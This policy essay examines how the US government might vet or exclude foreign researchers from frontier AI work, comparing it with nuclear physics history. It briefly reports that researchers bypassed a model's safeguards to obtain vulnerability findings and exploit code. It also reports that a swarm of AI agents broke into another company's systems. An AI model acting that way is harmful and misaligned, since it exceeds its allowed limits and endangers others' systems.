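In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of thinking. The commission proposed long-term federal contracts for AI companies but no rules on whom the programme could employ.

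In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy to apply AI to science using the department's data and computers. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that its backers compared it to the Manhattan Project. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it did not take over the leading work in its field, which stayed with private companies.

In September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies agreed to voluntary standards known as the White House accord. They promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord morally binding. The reported terms cover how AI models behave and include nothing about who may build them.

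Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy and report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other members he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. At its first meeting in October, the group set up committees on reporting incidents, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, and the president's science advisers agreed to study AI's risks, according to Asianet Newsable.

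None of this gives the Force power over hiring, though Clayton's office and the Office of Personnel Management take part in the government's own vetting.

Of the three, only the Genesis Mission involves direct control over people, because the Energy Department decides which foreign scientists may enter its laboratories.

### The senators' request

The Department of Energy approved about 3,200 Chinese citizens to work at its 17 laboratories in fiscal 2024, according to The Tribune. The figure excludes permanent residents. In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from the laboratories altogether.

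The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help its intelligence services, and that the government intimidates Chinese people abroad. They thought vetting could not remove that danger, and doubted that the department could check so many people properly when China was hiding some researchers' ties to the Communist Party. A month earlier, a House investigation had reported that about 2,000 Chinese citizens were working in the laboratories by 2025. It had also found more than 4,000 papers written jointly with Chinese institutions.

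The argument about intimidation is stronger than much of what officials once said about communists, because it does not assume that anyone is disloyal. A physicist who dislikes the Chinese government may still give in if police visit her parents. But police could also visit the parents of a Chinese-born American citizen, whom the ban would not affect. The argument about numbers is weaker, because the department could hire more investigators or admit fewer people.

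Wright does not appear to have announced a ban since then. Any ban would apply to the government's laboratories, so a Chinese researcher could still work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Export law applies within private companies. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even a colleague in the same office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the rule and its limits. A "foreign person" here is anyone who is not an American citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, so the rule does not apply to an engineer with a green card, regardless of citizenship.

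Aerospace and semiconductor companies have been subject to this rule for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how a company applies for a licence when the technology requires one. Each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the person might pass the technology on. The employee can't work with the controlled technology until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Under separate rules for weapons technology, officials refuse licences for Chinese nationals as a matter of policy.

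| Employee | Ordinary work at an AI company | Export-controlled technology | Secret government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen | Yes | Yes | With a clearance |
| Permanent resident | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Citizen of a partner country on a work visa | Yes | Sometimes needs a licence | Rarely |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Often needs a licence, which officials refuse for weapons technology | Rarely |

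Nobody is sure how much of an AI company's work belongs in the third column. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. A model's answers might also be controlled technology, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company cannot always know beforehand whether an answer will be controlled, and if the employee is a Chinese national, the company may have broken the law by allowing the test.

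### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

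In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

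Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick applied the order to foreigners from every country, so even a British engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence.

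Lawyers doubted that he had the authority. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis against some of Anthropic's staff than against its customers.

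On 18 June, members of the House asked the Commerce Department about its new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

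Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign staff without a licence had lacked lawful access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

Excluding these employees did not fix the fault Amazon had found in the safeguards. Anthropic fixed it by training a better filter. Lutnick probably chose export law because he could use it immediately, and export law sorts people by nationality. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

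Some officials did want to restrict foreign staff as a goal in itself. Just Security cites a report in The Information that they had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models. The companies objected, and the idea was not included in an executive order on AI that Trump issued on 2 June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the letter would convince many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether any did.

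### The offer of help with vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had taken a gentler approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies' help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies are free to decline. The memorandum does not set a standard for employees or mention their nationality.

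Companies have a practical reason to want the government's help with vetting. Most of the leading labs are based in California, where an employer who pays for an investigative report on an applicant must describe the inquiry, get the applicant's written permission and offer them a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

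This would solve the company's problem, but the researcher could lose a job over a file that neither the researcher nor the employer had read. Applicants to the Atomic Energy Commission were once in much the same position. People refused a clearance have won rights since then, but those rights might not apply to a researcher who was never seeking access to government secrets.

### Proven theft and suspected spies

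The strongest evidence of a threat from inside the companies is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The files described the chips and computing systems that Google uses to train its models.

The second case is still open. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. They also say searches found similar components and photographs of other parts of the building. OpenAI dismissed him, and he has pleaded not guilty. Clayton cited the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say a foreign government was behind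 it.

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint. Export law does not count permanent residents as "foreign persons", so a licence requirement like the one in Lutnick's letter would not have applied to him. A ban on Chinese citizens would not have applied to him either.

That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" China had spies in both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he called for background checks and possibly for hiring rules like those in aerospace. He accused nobody by name and said he did not want a witch hunt. But Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he expected the government to ban Chinese citizens from the labs, and that he found this sad because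 they were his friends.

Coxon gave little evidence beyond saying that colleagues talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. It is still plausible, since the Google case shows that someone can steal AI secrets for China from inside a leading company. But even if each company had a few spies, a manager would have almost no reason to suspect any particular Chinese colleague. Coxon also said that China could hack the labs at any time and was copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Neither method requires an insider, so a hiring ban would not stop them.

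Others have called for tighter control in more general terms. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, described weak oversight of the AI companies and their foreign staff as a national security threat. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should take responsibility for security at the labs rather than leave it as a business decision.

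### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the government judged a whole company, Anthropic, unfit to supply it. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the AI models it bought "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused the contract terms because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also prohibited defence contractors from using its models in their government work. Anthropic was still challenging the label in court in June.

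The dispute was about what the military could do with the models, not about leaks or spies. The Pentagon had a serious argument, because a commander who relies on a model in wartime needs to know that the supplier will not switch it off. That justifies buying from another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to restrict which models contractors may use, especially for work unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

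Trump turned the argument into a general rule in his June memorandum. He told agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats.

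Some people in the industry saw Lutnick's letter as further punishment for Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether it was punishment or extreme caution about national security. In Anthropic's own tests, several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything in the Amazon report, yet the government put no export controls on them. This supports the punishment explanation. But the administration says it acted because Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks.

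Anthropic kept employing researchers after it lost the government's business. By June, a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had hundreds of millions of users outside the military and civil service.

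## How far does the history of physics predict who a national AI project would admit?

The history of physics is a fairly good guide to how officials would choose people for a national AI project. They would probably make exceptions for researchers they needed, and they might well extend their checks to people who handled no secrets. The history is a poor guide to how many people they would turn away, because by 1954 the government paid for nearly all academic physics research, whereas private companies pay for frontier AI, and because AI depends far more on immigrants than physics did. In December 2026 the United States had no national AI project, meaning one that the government directs and keeps secret, so any forecast is partly a guess about how a president or Congress would design it.

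### Exceptions for people the project needs

General Groves cleared Oppenheimer because he needed him, while the Army drafted or refused Oppenheimer's students. The Commerce Department made a loosely similar exception in June 2026, when it let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. But that exception covered a whole workforce, and officials did not say they made it out of need.

The deemed-export licence is closer to Oppenheimer's waiver, because officials grant it to one employee at a time. According to Just Security, they can attach conditions, such as requiring the company to follow a written plan for who may see what. A famous researcher helped by a company's lawyers would presumably do better than a new graduate.

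This pattern seems the most likely of those from physics to recur, because officials in a hurry have a reason to overlook doubts about people they can't replace. But Groves needed only one director, while a frontier AI lab might need exceptions for dozens of Chinese-born researchers. If officials granted them all, the rule would have little effect.

An exception also lasts only as long as the project needs the person. Szilard and Oppenheimer both had less protection once the bomb was finished. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, describes a "relentless" pace towards recursive self-improvement. This is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. If he is right, the companies may soon need fewer people, and researchers admitted as exceptions could quickly lose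 their places.

### Rules that reach open research

Congress took three years to extend its checks from weapons scientists to students of relativity. The nearest parallel in AI is the campaign against Chinese citizens at the Energy Department's laboratories, which two senior Republican senators renewed in June 2026, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). Much of the work at those laboratories is unclassified, so a ban based on nationality would exclude many people who never see classified material.

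In physics, the rules spread through federal funding. Senators could require FBI reports on fellows because the Atomic Energy Commission was paying them. They have no such power over an engineer at a private AI company. The Atomic Energy Act also made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it existed, but no statute does this for AI results, so a professor who invents a better way to train models can normally publish it.

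Congress could change that. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes treating the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would leave most AI development unregulated. But methods for building large models often work for small ones too, so a secrecy law aimed at a few companies could easily restrict university research.

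Without a statute, officials have relied on requests. The White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a few approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI limited the release but said such a process should not become the long-term default. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it.

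These requests restrict who may use a model, and nobody has reported that they restrict who may build one. Personnel checks are therefore likely to spread to open, government-funded AI research, as they did in physics, but much less likely to reach privately funded research unless Congress passes a secrecy law.

### Critics who stay and critics who leave

Investigators pursued Condon and Oppenheimer partly because the two men had opposed powerful people on atomic policy. The closest case in AI involves a company, Anthropic, which became subject to export controls three months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them, so it is still unclear whether they were a punishment.

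Anthropic recovered much faster than Condon, whose opponents pursued him for most of a decade. By December 2026 the White House was repeating in public a statement that Anthropic had written with OpenAI. A company with large revenues and good lawyers can survive official displeasure that would end an individual's career.

No AI researcher is known to have lost a post because the government disliked their views on policy, so the physics record is of little use for predicting what happens to private employees who dissent. It is more relevant to a secret project, where officials could quietly drop advisers by ending their access. President Trump has already withdrawn clearances from people who opposed him.

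Some critics have excluded themselves by resigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly about the race to build more powerful AI. He was one of several employees of major companies who resigned with such warnings, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Coxon said many colleagues had accepted that the race would go on and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

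Bengio's letter, published on 8 October, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He later told CBS News that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

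It is too early to tell whether the people who left lost influence, but they did get attention. The president of the European Commission offered to hold talks with the largest labs about pacing their work. In September, Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal. When Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, and he thought their speeches were very similar to his own.

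The resignations probably weren't responsible for much of this. OpenAI had already disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which was alarming enough by itself. A grant as large as LawZero's was probably in preparation before Coxon spoke. Meanwhile Trump, whose administration would set up any national project in the near future, dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

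Bengio is also an unusual outsider because, unlike an ordinary engineer who resigns, he has a famous name and his own laboratory. Money may matter less than it did for the Berkeley physicists, because Anthropic's IPO made many of its employees millionaires. But the IPO also gave those who kept their shares a reason to want the company to succeed.

Secrecy would increase what researchers give up by leaving. Coxon could describe the mood inside Anthropic to a magazine, but someone who left a classified project might be unable to discuss what had alarmed them, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, he had to hide his reasons from his colleagues. If enough cautious researchers followed Bengio's advice, a national project might end up with few internal critics without having excluded anyone. Those who stayed might still lose their influence,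 as Oppenheimer did when the government removed him as an adviser.

### Allies

Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear information in 1946, and full cooperation on weapons took twelve years to return. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered citizens of every allied country. Officials relaxed it first for around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and allies had to wait only a few more days.

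Britain needed years to build its own bomb, but an allied government or company that loses access to an American model today can download a Chinese one the same day. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators argued in August that sudden restrictions by a "black-box" process would lead customers abroad to adopt Chinese models as a precaution. The senators asked for public rules set by statute.

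That commercial pressure makes a twelve-year exclusion unlikely for models that American companies want to sell. The comparison with physics is stronger for a model that the government kept for its own use, because there would be no customers to lose and so little commercial pressure to open access.

### Private companies, copied weights and immigrant staff

Private ownership makes exclusion less likely because companies can resist it, as they did when officials suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models. But if a national project made AI companies dependent on federal contracts, they might agree to enforce exclusions, as the universities that ran nuclear laboratories did.

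Models are easy to copy, which pushes officials the other way. Klaus Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union how to build a bomb, but he could not supply the uranium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Missing one spy could therefore do more damage than it did in 1945, so officials have a better reason to accept that they will wrongly refuse some people.

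But this is mainly an argument for guarding the weights. Few employees need to copy them, so a company can restrict copying without judging everyone else's loyalty.

Exclusion would hurt the country much more now than it did in the 1950s, because so many AI researchers are immigrants. The Army could keep David Bohm out of Los Alamos and find another theorist. But by MacroPolo's count, researchers educated in China make up more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions, and there is no reserve of equally good people to replace them. This should make officials more reluctant to impose a ban.

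### Who may know about the weaknesses in encryption

A small group of insiders has already formed around weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses.

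VandeHei reports that Google has made similar progress, but less of it. None of the companies has cracked encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this at the time. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies' statement suggested that they were still running tests. In the statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research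 will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

This resembles the physicists' voluntary self-censorship of 1940. The insiders now are some employees of the companies and some American officials. British officials seem to know something too, since a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Most academic cryptographers, who would normally check such a result, are outsiders.

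Nobody has reported whether nationality decides who joins the research teams. But people who work closely with the NSA may eventually need to see classified material, which requires a clearance that few foreign citizens can get. A national project could begin this way, with a few cleared employees at each company and no public announcement.

Outsiders may also lose the use of AI models for this research. Both companies are strengthening their models' safeguards to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Independent researchers, who cannot read the findings, will therefore also find it harder to reproduce them. Nuclear physicists without clearance were once in a similar position.

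The case for secrecy is unusually strong here. The danger is specific, and it should shrink with time because newer encryption standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Once everyone else has moved, the findings will threaten little except old messages that someone has stored. Much of the data covered by the Atomic Energy Act did not become less dangerous in this way. But secrecy can only delay the danger, because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and another country's researchers could find them independently.

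### What each policy would permit

The table shows how a hypothetical Chinese citizen on a work visa, who trains models at a company in San Francisco, would probably fare under four policies. Her parents live in Chengdu. She sometimes tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, and she wants to join the small group that handles the model weights.

| Policy | Training models | Testing for weapons risks | Handling the weights |
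|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese citizens | No | No | No |
| Clearance for all staff on high-risk models | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Graded vetting | Yes, after a review of her foreign contacts | Probably not | Perhaps, after the strictest checks and with a licence if needed |
| Little new restriction | Yes | Only if export law allows it | Yes, if her employer agrees and export law allows it |

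Supporters of a ban argue that investigators cannot vet so many people properly and that the Chinese government could threaten her parents. The senators have made this case only about government laboratories, and applying it to private companies would go much further. A ban would be simple to enforce and would not require anyone to judge her character.

Such a ban would have missed the Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The company says it used its own AI models to work out who had planted the recorder, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). A camera it then installed filmed him checking behind the television where the recorder had been hidden. Like most of the atomic spies, he was exposed by evidence of what he had allegedly done rather than by a background check.

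In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose stricter vetting for employees with more sensitive access. Most employees would only have their immigration status verified and their names checked against official watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the strictest checks. Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

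This policy matches the burden to the possible harm, which the loyalty tests of the 1950s failed to do. Its weak point is the review of foreign contacts. The model is an existing rule on weapons technology, under which nationality alone does not bar someone. But regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens are warning signs under that rule. The researcher in San Francisco telephones her parents every week and visits them every year. A strict reviewer could refuse her for that. Applied that strictly, the rule would exclude most Chinese-born staff, even though place of birth is not one of its criteria. The search that led investigators to Wen Ho Lee had a similar flaw.

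She would probably lose her work on weapons risks in any case, because officials refuse licences for Chinese citizens to see weapons technology. Khawam and Schnabel accept this and would keep such employees out of those tests but let them do other work. Arnold's plan would affect her more. It would require federal vetting and a clearance for people working on high-risk models. He does not mention nationality, but foreign citizens rarely get clearances, so the plan would affect her much as a ban would.

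Those who want few restrictions argue that researchers like her would otherwise leave, or never come. Khawam and Schnabel share this worry and note that China actively recruits AI researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country. But coercion and theft are risks, and an employer competing to release the next model has a weak incentive to spend time on checks. A policy of openness would have to rely on protecting the weights and watching for suspicious behaviour.

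China has meanwhile made going home less attractive. Some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that officials extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives in September 2026. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes wider exit bans that month on citizens the government considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

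The United States did something similar in the 1950s when it stopped Chinese students with useful skills from leaving. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that trips back to China might now be "one way" (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). The researcher in San Francisco would therefore think hard before returning to Chengdu. This weakens the argument that American restrictions would send her there, though she could still go to Canada or Europe.

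The travel limits also strengthen the case for openness. The Straits Times article suggests that ambitious Chinese engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them too important to let go. An American ban would turn them away just as they were trying to leave.
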